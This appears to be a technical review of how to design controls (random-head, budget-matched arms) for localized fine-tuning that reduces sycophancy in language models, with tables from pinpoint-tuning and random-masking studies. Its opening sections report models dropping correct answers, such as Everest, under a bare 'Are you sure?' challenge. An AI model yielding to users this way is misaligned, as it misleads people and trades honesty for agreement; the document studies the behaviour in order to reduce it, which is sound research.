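# Random-component and budget-matched controls for localized fine-tuning against sycophancy

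## Localized fine-tuning against sycophancy and the question a control answers

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with the user against what it would otherwise answer, for example by dropping a correct answer because the user doubts it. Developers can reduce it by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples of the behavior they want. Localized fine-tuning updates only a few chosen parts of the model. Researchers who use it tend to claim that it works because those parts produce the sycophancy. That claim needs a control, a second training run that is identical except that the parts are chosen at random.

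### Sycophancy under "Are you sure?"

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) recorded a typical case in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. A user asks Llama-2-13B Chat, Meta's 2023 open model, for the highest mountain in the world, and the model correctly answers that it is Mount Everest, at 8,848 meters. The user then writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving a reason or suggesting another mountain. The model apologizes for what it calls a tiny mistake and changes its answer to Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador, at 6,310 meters.

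The challenge follows the test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants and linked it to training on human feedback, because people comparing two replies tend to prefer the one that matches the user's views. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), however, preferred replies are only somewhat more validating on average, and often in places where agreement is appropriate. Still, the tendency to drop a stated answer under a bare objection does seem to come from the later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 13 open checkpoints, from raw pretrained models to released assistants, and found it largely absent from the pretrained models and present in every later checkpoint.

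How often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged depends heavily on the model and the wording. Yao and colleagues put the range in earlier work at 10 to 80% of correct answers. Llama-2-13B abandoned 81% of its correct answers and apologized almost every time. Newer models can be much steadier. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave the same challenge to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and let it write a long reply before settling on a final answer. It abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Current models still have the problem, though. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, reports that UNESCO and University College London got 15 of them to give up correct answers about the climate. Any remedy should also be judged by how many wrong answers the model corrects, because a model that never changed its answer would keep every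 correct answer but also every wrong one.

### Layers, heads and frozen parameters

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First, a set of attention heads adds information from other tokens. Then an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, or plain feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

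Each attention head uses four projection matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token attends to another, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, 40 in each of its 40 layers. One head's share of each matrix is 5,120 by 128 numbers, so a head has about 2.6 million parameters, and 64 heads have 168 million, or 1.3% of the model's 13 billion.

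In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. A frozen parameter is still used in every computation, but training doesn't change its value. Full fine-tuning freezes nothing, while localized fine-tuning freezes everything outside a chosen set of components. A component here is any unit that can be trained or frozen separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a layer.

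Fine-tuning some components can also change the outputs of frozen components in later layers. A frozen MLP block in layer 30 takes its input from the residual stream, so if heads in layer 16 change, the block's output changes too.

### Pinpoint tuning

Chen and colleagues introduced pinpoint tuning, the best-known localized method against sycophancy. It finds the attention heads most closely tied to sycophancy and trains only those.

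The search starts from pairs of prompts. Each pair shares a question and the model's answer to it. In one prompt, the user then says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"; in the other, the user says "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" The two prompts are almost identical in length and wording, so a difference in how the model reacts must come from the user's disagreement.

Next comes a number for how sycophantic the model's reaction is. Chen and colleagues took two candidate replies, one that begins "Apologies" and one that begins "Yes, I'm sure", and compared the model's normalized logits *y* for their opening tokens:

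F = y(Apologies) / (y(Apologies) + y(Yes))

The closer F is to 1, the more the model leans toward apologizing.

To find out which heads push F up, they used path patching. They ran the model on the disagreeing prompt and replaced the output of a single head with the output which that head produces on the agreeing prompt. Every other head kept its original output. Then they recomputed F and took the relative change:

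effect of the head = (F after the swap − F before the swap) / F before the swap

For example, if F falls from 0.90 to 0.854, the head's effect is about −5%. Each head's score is its average effect over many prompt pairs, and the heads are ranked by score. In Llama-2-13B, the two heads the paper singles out lowered F by 5.1% (head 35 in layer 31) and 3.8% (head 39 in layer 16), and only about 4% of all heads had a noteworthy effect. The ranking makes some intuitive sense, because the top 64 heads gave the user's challenge an average attention score of 0.46, against 0.15 for the other heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Google's Gemma-3, where the sycophancy-linked heads concentrate on the later part of the dialogue.

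This ranking scores each head only by its direct effect on the first word of the reply. Because the other heads keep their old outputs, a head that affects the reply through another head can score near zero. The score also does not measure whether the model then keeps or drops its answer.

The knockout check tests whether the behavior depends on the top-ranked heads by disabling them. The researchers worked down the ranking one head at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over the agreeing prompts, which removes any information the head contributed about the disagreement. Llama-2-13B's rate of apologizing fell from 100% to 18%, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 40% or slightly more. This is decent evidence that the behavior depends on these heads, but not that they are the best heads to train, since a knockout involves no learning.

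The method then trains the projection matrices of the top K heads, with all other heads and all MLP blocks frozen. In models whose heads share keys and values, it trains only the query and output matrices. Chen and colleagues chose K by trying several values on Llama-2-13B and scaled it for other model sizes, which gave 32 heads for 7-billion-parameter models, 64 for the 13B and 192 for the 70B.

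The training examples are short dialogues built from questions in MMLU, MATH, AQuA and TriviaQA. Each contains a question, a first answer, a challenge to that answer and a reply for the model to imitate. The reply explains and maintains the first answer if it was right, and gives the correct explanation and apologizes if it was wrong. Training on these examples therefore teaches the model to keep correct answers and give up wrong ones, whichever parameters are trained.

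### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared pinpoint tuning with full fine-tuning on the same data. They measured sycophancy in two ways, using only questions the model had first answered correctly. Confidence is the share of cases in which the model does not admit a mistake when challenged, and truthfulness is the share in which it keeps its correct answer. To measure side effects of the training, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, among other measures. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text have moved from the original model's, with zero meaning no change.

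| Llama-2-13B Chat | Original | Full fine-tuning | Pinpoint tuning (64 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | none | 13.0 billion | 168 million |
| Confidence (%) | 0.08 | 61.55 | 71.92 |
| Truthfulness (%) | 18.89 | 84.06 | 86.72 |
| Accuracy before the challenge (%) | 48.96 | 34.27 | 46.99 |
| Accuracy after the challenge (%) | 30.34 | 32.12 | 47.55 |
| GSM8K (%) | 33.89 | 25.32 | 35.48 |
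| KL divergence | – | 0.0476 | 0.0026 |

Full fine-tuning achieved 96% of pinpoint tuning's improvement in truthfulness, but it had larger side effects. It lowered the model's GSM8K score by more than eight points and shifted its predictions about eighteen times as far as pinpoint tuning did. Accuracy before the challenge also fell by almost 15 points, so the model had fewer correct answers to keep, and its accuracy after the challenge hardly improved. The truthfulness score doesn't capture this loss because it excludes the questions that the model now gets wrong from the start.

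These 2024 results come from models that are now several generations old, and the pattern varied even among them. Full fine-tuning nearly destroyed Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA, a reasoning test (65.76 to 8.21). In the Qwen series, it changed GSM8K scores by less than one point at every size, and on the 72B model the two methods finished within half a point of each other on truthfulness. One possible reason is that full fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each update) for the two smaller Qwen models that was a tenth of the rate for Llama-2. Qwen differs from Llama-2 in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the learning rate was responsible, but part of the damage on Llama-2 may have come from setting it too high.

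Researchers still use the method. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reruns it as a baseline with 48 heads, and Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied it to a newer 3-billion-parameter model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, a different team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), call the wider family of methods "locate-then-update", describe it as a predominant approach to training models after pretraining, and ask whether the locating step is a placebo. They found that when all parameters can change, the attention components that matter for a task shift drastically during training. A ranking made before training may therefore be out of date by the time it ends.

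### Three explanations for one result

The runs in the table differ in at least two respects. Full fine-tuning trained many parameters without selecting among them, while pinpoint tuning trained few and chose its heads by path patching. Because these two differences occur together, reanalyzing the runs cannot separate their effects.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same problem in a sycophancy benchmark. Its designers compared objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it, and attributed the difference to timing. But at the weaker levels of pressure, only the early objections named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an alternative. With naming held constant, the timing effect reversed in three of five model conditions. A training experiment can apply the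 same remedy by running each missing condition as an arm, with everything else held fixed.

For pinpoint tuning, three explanations are open.

The training data may explain the drop in sycophancy, in which case any reasonable way of training the model on those dialogues would work and the choice of heads is incidental. The near-tie on truthfulness suggests this, as does the wording of the tuned model's replies. When asked about Everest again and challenged again, the model defended its answer in stock sentences taken almost word for word from the training template. The newer rerun also fits this explanation. Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on 1,600 labeled examples, once through small add-on matrices in every attention head and once through add-ons restricted to 32 pinpointed heads. The share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 24% to 1% with all heads and to 3%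 with the pinpointed ones, so the training worked even without selecting heads. These results don't show which method is better, because the difference is only two items on a 100-item test and the runs used different learning rates.

The data cannot explain the gap in side effects as easily, because full fine-tuning used the same data and damaged the model. The second explanation may account for the gap, since training few parameters could protect the model regardless of which ones are trained. Chen and colleagues also tested LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them, without looking for the parts responsible for a behavior. On Llama-2-13B, LoRA preserved the model's math ability without any localization, scoring 37.91 on GSM8K, higher than pinpoint tuning. Its truthfulness was 79.66%, seven points lower than with pinpoint tuning.

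Researchers disagree about whether training only a small number of parameters protects a model in general. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) repeats the common finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) finds no such benefit on a small Qwen model when both methods have learned the same amount. On MMLU, for instance, full fine-tuning lost 188 previously correct answers and LoRA lost 176. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) varied the learning rate on Llama-2-7B and other models, and found that for any LoRA run there was a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. If that holds for sycophancy, the damage in the table comes partly from a badly chosen learning rate, and the apparent benefit of training few parameters is really the benefit of gentler training.

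The third explanation, which gives pinpoint tuning its name, is that these particular heads produce the sycophancy, so training them fixes it with little disturbance elsewhere. The knockout supports the premise, and Mytsyk and colleagues included a random comparison in theirs. Disabling the 32 selected heads left a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 after disabling 32 random heads. But they did not include random heads in the training comparison. Pinpointing also did not prevent side effects in their case. With a different prompt format, accuracy on questions without user pressure fell 15 points for the pinpoint-tuned model and rose six points for the model with add-ons in every head.

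Another arm in the 2024 paper tests random deletion after training, so it is not a control for training randomly chosen components. DARE takes the fully fine-tuned model, discards a random 98.71% of the changes and scales up the remainder, so that the number of changed parameters matches pinpoint tuning. GSM8K stayed low, at 26.91, and Chen and colleagues concluded that one has to identify the relevant modules first. But training in this arm updated the whole model, and choosing components at random before training could give a quite different result. In the same paper, training 64 randomly chosen heads recovered most of the gain.

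### Which arms tell the explanations apart

A random-head control separates the effect of training few parameters from the effect of training the particular heads selected. It compares a selected arm, which trains the top-ranked heads, with a random arm, which trains the same number of randomly chosen heads on the same data. If the selected arm does better, the improvement can be attributed to the selection. A tie gives no evidence that the selection helped on that measure.

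Comparing the random arm with full fine-tuning separates the effect of the data from the effect of training only a few parameters. Neither targets specific components, and they differ in how much of the model they train. The comparison only works if full fine-tuning gets its own search for a good learning rate and stopping point. In the 2024 comparison, full fine-tuning got half as many training steps as pinpoint tuning, and the published numbers don't show how a gentler full run on Llama-2 would have performed.

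The remaining question is whether the effect depends on the data or on the particular heads. The random arm tests half of this, since random heads that match the selected arm's result on the same dialogues would show that the data work without specially chosen heads. Testing the other half requires training the selected heads on the same questions and correct answers, but with the challenges removed. This control matters because disabling the top heads in the knockout sharply reduced apologies without any training data. Any training that disturbs those heads might have some of the same effect, which could then be wrongly attributed to the carefully built dialogues.

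A complete experiment therefore needs five arms:

| Arm | What it trains | Data | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | none | baseline for every gain and every side effect |
| Full fine-tuning | all parameters, with its own learning-rate search | challenge dialogues | against the random arm: does training few parameters help? |
| Selected | the top K heads | challenge dialogues | the claim under test |
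| Random | K heads drawn at random, over several draws | challenge dialogues | against the selected arm: does the choice of heads help? |
| Selected, neutral data | the top K heads | the same questions without challenges | against the selected arm: do the dialogues help? |

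## Why small random subsets of a model often train well

Research on parameter-efficient fine-tuning gives good reason to expect that training just 64 arbitrary attention heads out of 1,600 will change a model considerably.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model by training a small number of parameters and freezing the rest. The trainable parameters can be part of the original model, as in pinpoint tuning, or added to it, as in LoRA. Engineers mostly use these methods to save memory, since an optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter it updates. Most designers of these methods have a theory about where the trainable parameters should go, and for years they treated random placement as the baseline a good theory should beat.

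### Random Masking

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested how well a model trains when its trainable weights are chosen at random. They used an independent Bernoulli draw for each weight in the query and value matrices of every attention layer, making it trainable with probability p and freezing it otherwise. The draws used no information about the task or the model's behavior, and the resulting pattern of trainable and frozen weights, called the mask, stayed the same for the whole run.

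Xu and Zhang used three sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, and eleven tasks. Eight tasks came from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The others were a sentiment test (SST-2) and two sets of questions about passages (SQuAD and DROP). Each task had 1,000 training examples. For every method and task, they tried six learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, and they averaged three runs.

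| Average score over 11 tasks | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random mask, 0.1% of parameters | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random mask, 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Random masks that trained 0.1% of the parameters performed about as well as full fine-tuning at every model size. Differences of less than a point in the average score are too small to rank the methods, because one task can shift the average by more than that. For example, on CB, one of the eleven tasks, OPT-13b scored 89.3 with a 10% mask and 76.2 with a 5% mask.

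The smallest masks hurt the small models much more than the large one, but the same percentage of a large model contains many more weights. Training about 130,000 random weights (0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest) came within a point of full fine-tuning at all three sizes. Pinpoint tuning trains over a thousand times as many weights.

The number of weights that need training also depends on the task and the amount of data. Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3b on all 27,300 examples of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Full fine-tuning scored 81.2, a 0.1% mask 80.1 and a 0.001% mask only 72.2. On the full sentiment data, which is larger but easier, the 0.001% mask lost just 0.3 points.

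They also tried Llama-2-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in the pinpoint-tuning paper, on four of the tasks. Training only 0.001% of its parameters beat full fine-tuning on two tasks, came within 0.2 points on another and fell 2.9 points short on the last.

### Why sparse masks need large learning rates

These results depend heavily on the learning rate. On the sentiment task with OPT-13b, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 for a 1% mask, 0.001 for a 0.1% mask, 0.01 for a 0.01% mask and 0.1 for a 0.001% mask. The best rate rose tenfold for each tenfold cut in trainable weights. Other tasks followed the same trend less closely. A rate of 0.1 would normally ruin a language model, and the other methods diverged quickly at such rates.

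A toy model shows why the best learning rate rises when fewer weights are trained. Suppose the output is the sum of 1,000 weights and training has to raise it by 1. Each weight has to move by 0.001 if all of them can change, but by 0.1 if only ten can. In plain gradient descent on the squared error, each step moves every trainable weight by the learning rate times the remaining error. At a rate of 0.001, the full model removes the whole error in one step, because 1,000 weights each move by 0.001. The ten-weight version removes only 1% of the remaining error per step, so it needs about 460 steps to remove 99% of the original error. At a rate of 0.1, the ten-weight version finishes in one step, but the full model moves 100 times too far and diverges.

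In general, the loss (the training error) forms a surface over the trainable weights. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the surface's curvature, and its norm gives the sharpest curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is too large for that curvature. In the toy model, the sharpest curvature equals the number of trainable weights, so it drops from 1,000 to 10 when the number of trainable weights does.

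Xu and Zhang found the same pattern in the OPT models. Sparser masks tolerated large learning rates because they had smaller Hessian norms, meaning flatter loss surfaces. They also needed large rates because their trained weights ended up further from their starting values, even though fewer weights moved. At small rates the sparse runs underfitted, but they kept improving when trained for longer, so they had enough capacity and needed more training.

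For linear regression with many more weights than examples, they derived the effect mathematically. If a mask keeps a share p of the weights, then

curvature with the mask ≈ p × curvature without it

for each of the main directions of the loss surface. The highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature, so it grows roughly as 1/p. A lower bound on the expected squared distance to the solution also grows as the curvature shrinks. This analysis covers a linear model and plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales every weight's step, so the formula explains the trend but can't tell anyone which rate to use.

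### Why random masks had looked weak

Three years earlier, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, reported a much worse result for a random subset. They fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 330 million parameters, on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Full fine-tuning averaged 82.5, and training a random 0.5% of the weights averaged 76.8. Their method, which trained the 0.5% with the highest Fisher information, averaged 82.6. A weight's Fisher information is roughly its average squared gradient, so it measures how strongly the weight affects the output. They concluded that selecting the weights this way was valuable.

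But they searched only three learning rates, and the highest was 0.0001. Xu and Zhang later tested random masks of the same relative size on OPT-1.3b and found that the best rate was 0.0001 or higher on ten of eleven tasks, and above 0.0001 on four. The random arm in 2021 was probably training too slowly. Its results on two paraphrase tasks fit this explanation. It fell short by 8.8 points on MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, but by only 3.3 on QQP, which has 363,000. Both runs made the same number of passes through the data, so the MRPC run had far fewer steps in which to catch up. The two studies used different models, though, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

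The narrow learning-rate search may also have favored the selected weights. Weights with high Fisher information have large gradients, so the loss usually curves sharply along them and a small learning rate is enough. If all arms share one range of rates, that range can be too low for the random arm, so each arm needs its own search.

Pretraining seems to matter as well. Sung and colleagues also trained an image classifier from scratch on the CIFAR-10 dataset, updating a random 0.5% of the weights at a time after a short warm-up. It reached 74.8% accuracy, against 93.9% with standard training. Xu and Zhang used the same dataset but started from a pretrained image model. With a mask that left 0.01% of the weights trainable, it reached 97.8%, against 98.5% with full fine-tuning. The networks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but sparse training lost far less accuracy with the pretrained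 model, as one would expect if that model had already learned most of what the task required.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list v of d numbers. A fixed random projection P turned those numbers into a change to all the weights:

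θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d with which training reaches a satisfactory score, defined here as 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, a successor of BERT with hundreds of millions of parameters, training about 200 numbers was enough on MRPC and about 800 on QQP. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during the pretraining of a smaller RoBERTa model, and it tended to be lower for larger models.

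Geometry makes this less surprising. If a model has three weights and its good solutions all lie on one flat plane, almost any straight line through the starting point crosses that plane. Adjusting one number is therefore enough to reach a good solution, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Large pretrained models appear to have so many good solutions for an ordinary task that a random search space with a few hundred dimensions will usually contain one.

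A mask is a special case because it only allows movement along the axes of individual weights. If a weight has no effect on the task, its axis runs parallel to the plane and never meets it. If the weight has a small effect, its axis meets the plane far away, so training has to move the weight a long way. A mask with many random weights will almost certainly include some useful ones, but a mask with very few may not.

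The figure of 200 therefore doesn't mean that training 200 of a model's own weights would be enough, since the projection changes all of the model's weights. The 90% threshold is also lenient, because guessing gets half the answers right on a task with two equally common answers.

### Results in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the finding to newer models and to reinforcement learning, the standard way to teach a model to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

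In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on math and sorting tasks using 20 different random masks, each of which selected 1% of the weights in every matrix for training. Nearly all runs matched or beat full training. They kept the training seed fixed, so differences between runs reflect the choice of mask. Any two masks shared very few weights, so the successes can't all come from one special set of weights. Performance stayed close to full training with masks as small as 0.05%, but dropped sharply at 0.01% and below. The best learning rate rose as the masks became sparser, from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 for a 1% mask.

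They explain this with a version of the geometric argument. Reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs only slightly at each step, and only a few directions in weight space affect the outputs much, so almost any random subset with more weights than there are such directions can produce the same change. They estimated that the smaller model has about 44 of these directions, but they used only 150 saved gradients, which can't reveal more than 150 directions. The masks began to fail at around 49,000 weights, about a thousand times that estimate. The theory makes it plausible that random masks work but doesn't predict how small they can be.

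*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which trains a handful of numbers and spreads them over many layers through fixed random matrices, much like the projection in the work on intrinsic dimension. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

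Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity because the model has to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while a reward only indicates which answers worked. Pinpoint tuning is supervised, so the 13-parameter figure doesn't apply to it. Even so, their supervised runs worked best from about a million parameters upward, and 64 heads contain far more than that. The experiments cover only math, and Llama models responded less than Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

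There is less new evidence on random masks in supervised training. *SliceFine* (2025) trained a random 10% of each matrix in RoBERTa models, with scores comparable to training contiguous rows or columns. But the random masks changed at regular intervals, so each run updated more than 10% of the weights. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) cites earlier work in which a random mask outperformed LoRA on mathematical reasoning.

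A selected subset of weights can train well even if other subsets would work too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training only the weights that reinforcement learning would have changed anyway gives practically the same model as full training. This alone doesn't show that the subnetwork is special, because Adewuyi and colleagues matched full training with randomly chosen weights, though only in smaller models.

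### Where the choice still matters

Some subsets train better than others. At the same 1% budget, Adewuyi and colleagues got better results from a scattered random mask than from training only the first layer or only the last. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared several masks in reinforcement learning. The one that trained worst was limited to the "principal" half of the weights, those most involved in the dominant structure of each matrix, so choosing weights by a plausible theory of importance can lead to the wrong ones.

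Choosing which weights to train can also help a model retain earlier tasks. *Model-Dowser* (2026) uses an importance score to choose the weights in models that handle both images and text. In one comparison with a quarter of the weights trainable, training selected weights and training random ones gave nearly the same score on the new task (91.7 and 91.5), but the average over earlier tasks was 53.0 with selected weights and 49.0 with random ones. Comparing only the new-task scores would have missed this difference. The advantage was smaller when only 10% of the weights could change, and pinpoint tuning trains far less than that.

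*MechSparse* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) came closer to the pinpoint-tuning setting because it selected whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The researchers ranked the components of Ministral-8B by activation patching, which is related to path patching. They ran the model on an altered input, restored one component's original output and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then trained LoRA adapters on the chosen components. With 0.25% of the parameters trainable, the patching-based choice scored 0.511 on extracting names from Swahili text and a random choice scored 0.433, averaged over three seeds. With 1% trainable and only one run per arm, the random choice scored slightly higher on the same task, 0.600 to 0.583, and the two were practically tied on translation.

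The pattern makes sense if a small budget leaves little room for useless components, while a larger budget includes enough useful ones by chance. On the extraction task, the patching-based choice also did worse than ranking components by the size of their activations, which takes much less compute and scored 0.539. Ranking them by Fisher information, which had worked very well for individual weights in 2021, scored 0.338, well below random.

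### From scattered weights to whole heads, and from benchmarks to conversation

A scattered mask and a set of random heads can have the same number of trainable weights and still be very different interventions. If the 168 million trainable weights of pinpoint tuning were spread at random over the query and value matrices of Llama-2-13B, they would make up 8% of those matrices, or about 105,000 weights in each of the 1,600 heads. Any head that matters for sycophancy would then be partly trainable. Drawing 64 whole heads at random instead leaves 96% of the heads frozen, and these may include all the heads that matter.

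Xu and Zhang tested a milder kind of grouping, in which whole columns of each matrix were trainable. On OPT-13b, training columns gave an average score of 71.47 at 0.001% of the parameters, against 75.15 for scattered weights. At 1%, close to the share that pinpoint tuning trains, the difference was about one point (74.77 against 75.91). A head's weights are more concentrated than these columns, since they are all in one layer. The column results make it plausible that random heads train reasonably well, but confirming this requires an experiment with random heads.

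The tasks differ too. Most of the Random Masking benchmarks score one short answer as right or wrong. Training against sycophancy has to change how the model reacts a turn later, and that reaction should depend on whether the first answer was right. Xu and Zhang warn that more complex tasks may need more capacity than a sparse mask offers. But Morris and colleagues suspect that tiny updates work because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change. The Everest exchange may be similar, since the model already had the right answer.

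High scores on a new task also provide little evidence about side effects. Adewuyi and colleagues did not test how much their models forgot. They suspect that random masks make forgetting worse, because a random draw can include weights that reinforcement learning would not normally change.

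## Matching the budget: parameters, structure and training effort

A random arm tests the choice of heads only if it matches the selected arm in everything else. Both arms need the same number of trainable parameters, because training more parameters can improve the result whichever heads are trained. They also need the same structure, meaning the same kinds of components and matrices, and the same training effort, including the search for good settings. Full fine-tuning can't match the other arms in size or structure, because it is included to test the effect of size, but it needs the same training effort.

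### Counting parameters

When every attention head has its own keys and values, a head consists of four matrices of equal size:

parameters per head = 4 × hidden size × head size

The hidden size is the length of the vectors in the residual stream, and the head size is the length of the shorter vectors that an attention head computes with. Llama-2-13B has a hidden size of 5,120 and a head size of 128, so 64 heads contain 168 million parameters.

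Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. In Mistral-7B, each shared pair serves four heads, so training the pair for one selected head would also change three heads that should stay frozen. Pinpoint tuning therefore leaves the shared matrices frozen, which halves the count:

parameters per head = 2 × hidden size × head size

The number of heads alone doesn't define a budget, because the number of trainable parameters per head varies between models. In Mistral-7B, which has a hidden size of 4,096 and a head size of 128, 32 heads have 33.6 million trainable parameters. In Llama-2-7B, which has the same dimensions but doesn't share key and value projections between heads, 32 heads have 67.1 million.

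Published parameter counts are worth recomputing. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chen and colleagues list 14.2 billion trained parameters under full fine-tuning and 168 million under pinpoint tuning of 192 heads. Both figures match those for the 14B model, where pinpoint tuning used only 64 heads, so the 72B figures are probably copying errors.

Heads, layers and MLP blocks rarely have the same number of parameters. In Llama-2-13B, an MLP block consists of three 5,120 by 13,824 matrices, so it has exactly as many parameters as 81 attention heads.

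| Trained part of Llama-2-13B | Parameters | Equivalent number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 105 million | 40 |
| 64 heads | 168 million | 64 |
| One MLP block | 212 million | 81 |
| One whole layer | 317 million | 121 |
| 64 heads and one MLP block | 380 million | 145 |

No whole number of layers or blocks has the same number of parameters as 64 heads. To compare different kinds of components, an experimenter can choose a budget that each kind can nearly match. In this model, 80 heads, the attention in two layers and one MLP block each have between 209 and 213 million parameters. The experimenter can also keep the 64-head budget and train only part of an MLP block. Each of the block's 13,824 neurons has 15,360 parameters, so 10,923 neurons match 64 heads almost exactly.

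### Other comparisons in the pinpoint-tuning paper

Chen and colleagues compared pinpoint tuning on Llama-2-13B with several alternatives besides random heads. None can replace a random-head control, because each changes the budget, structure or training as well as which parameters are tuned.

One arm trained the top 64 heads together with the MLP block that path patching ranked highest. Confidence rose from 71.92% to 75.82%, but truthfulness fell from 86.72% to 84.79%, and accuracy before the challenge fell from 46.99% to 43.58%. Chen and colleagues concluded that training an MLP block does more harm than training heads. But this arm trained more than twice as many parameters as pinpoint tuning, so the harm may have come from the number of parameters rather than their type. Training 81 additional heads instead of the MLP block would distinguish between these explanations.

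The other alternatives were DARE and two versions of LoRA:

| Llama-2-13B Chat | Confidence (%) | Truthfulness (%) | StrategyQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 61.55 | 84.06 | 60.92 | 25.32 |
| DARE | 60.38 | 84.34 | 60.96 | 26.91 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 70.04 | 79.66 | 65.98 | 37.91 |
| LoRA on the selected heads only | 86.33 | 86.21 | 66.72 | 36.92 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.92 | 86.72 | 65.33 | 35.48 |

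DARE keeps a random 1.29% of the changes that full fine-tuning made and multiplies each by 1/(1 − 0.9871), or about 78, so the average change stays the same. The result should behave much like the fully fine-tuned model, and all four of its scores are within two points of that model's. The low GSM8K score therefore reflects the full fine-tuning that took place before DARE deleted the other changes.

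LoRA differs from pinpoint tuning in budget as well as location. It represents the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is the dimension they share. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains

rank × (*m* + *n*)

numbers instead of *m* × *n*. At rank 16, adapters (the add-on matrices) would have 13 million parameters if they covered only the query and value matrices of Llama-2-13B, and 63 million if they covered every matrix in every layer. Both are far below 168 million. LoRA's seven-point deficit in truthfulness could come from the smaller budget, the low rank or the lack of selection.

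LoRA on the selected heads comes closer to testing whether the selection matters. It beat ordinary LoRA by 16 points on confidence and 6.5 on truthfulness, but the two runs differ in both how many heads they train and which ones. The missing control is LoRA of the same rank on 64 random heads.

### Component type and matrix type

Equal counts aren't enough if the arms train different kinds of matrices. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides a rare set of matched arms, although the task is visual. The models had to match a point on an object in one photograph to the corresponding point in another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, Zhang identified 32 attention heads that compare the two photographs. Each arm then trained adapters on the same 2,000 examples.

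| Trained part of Qwen3-VL-8B | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 43.0 |
| Query and key matrices, 32 selected heads | 1.68 million | 71.2 |
| Query and key matrices, 32 random heads in the same layers | 1.69 million | 67.7 |
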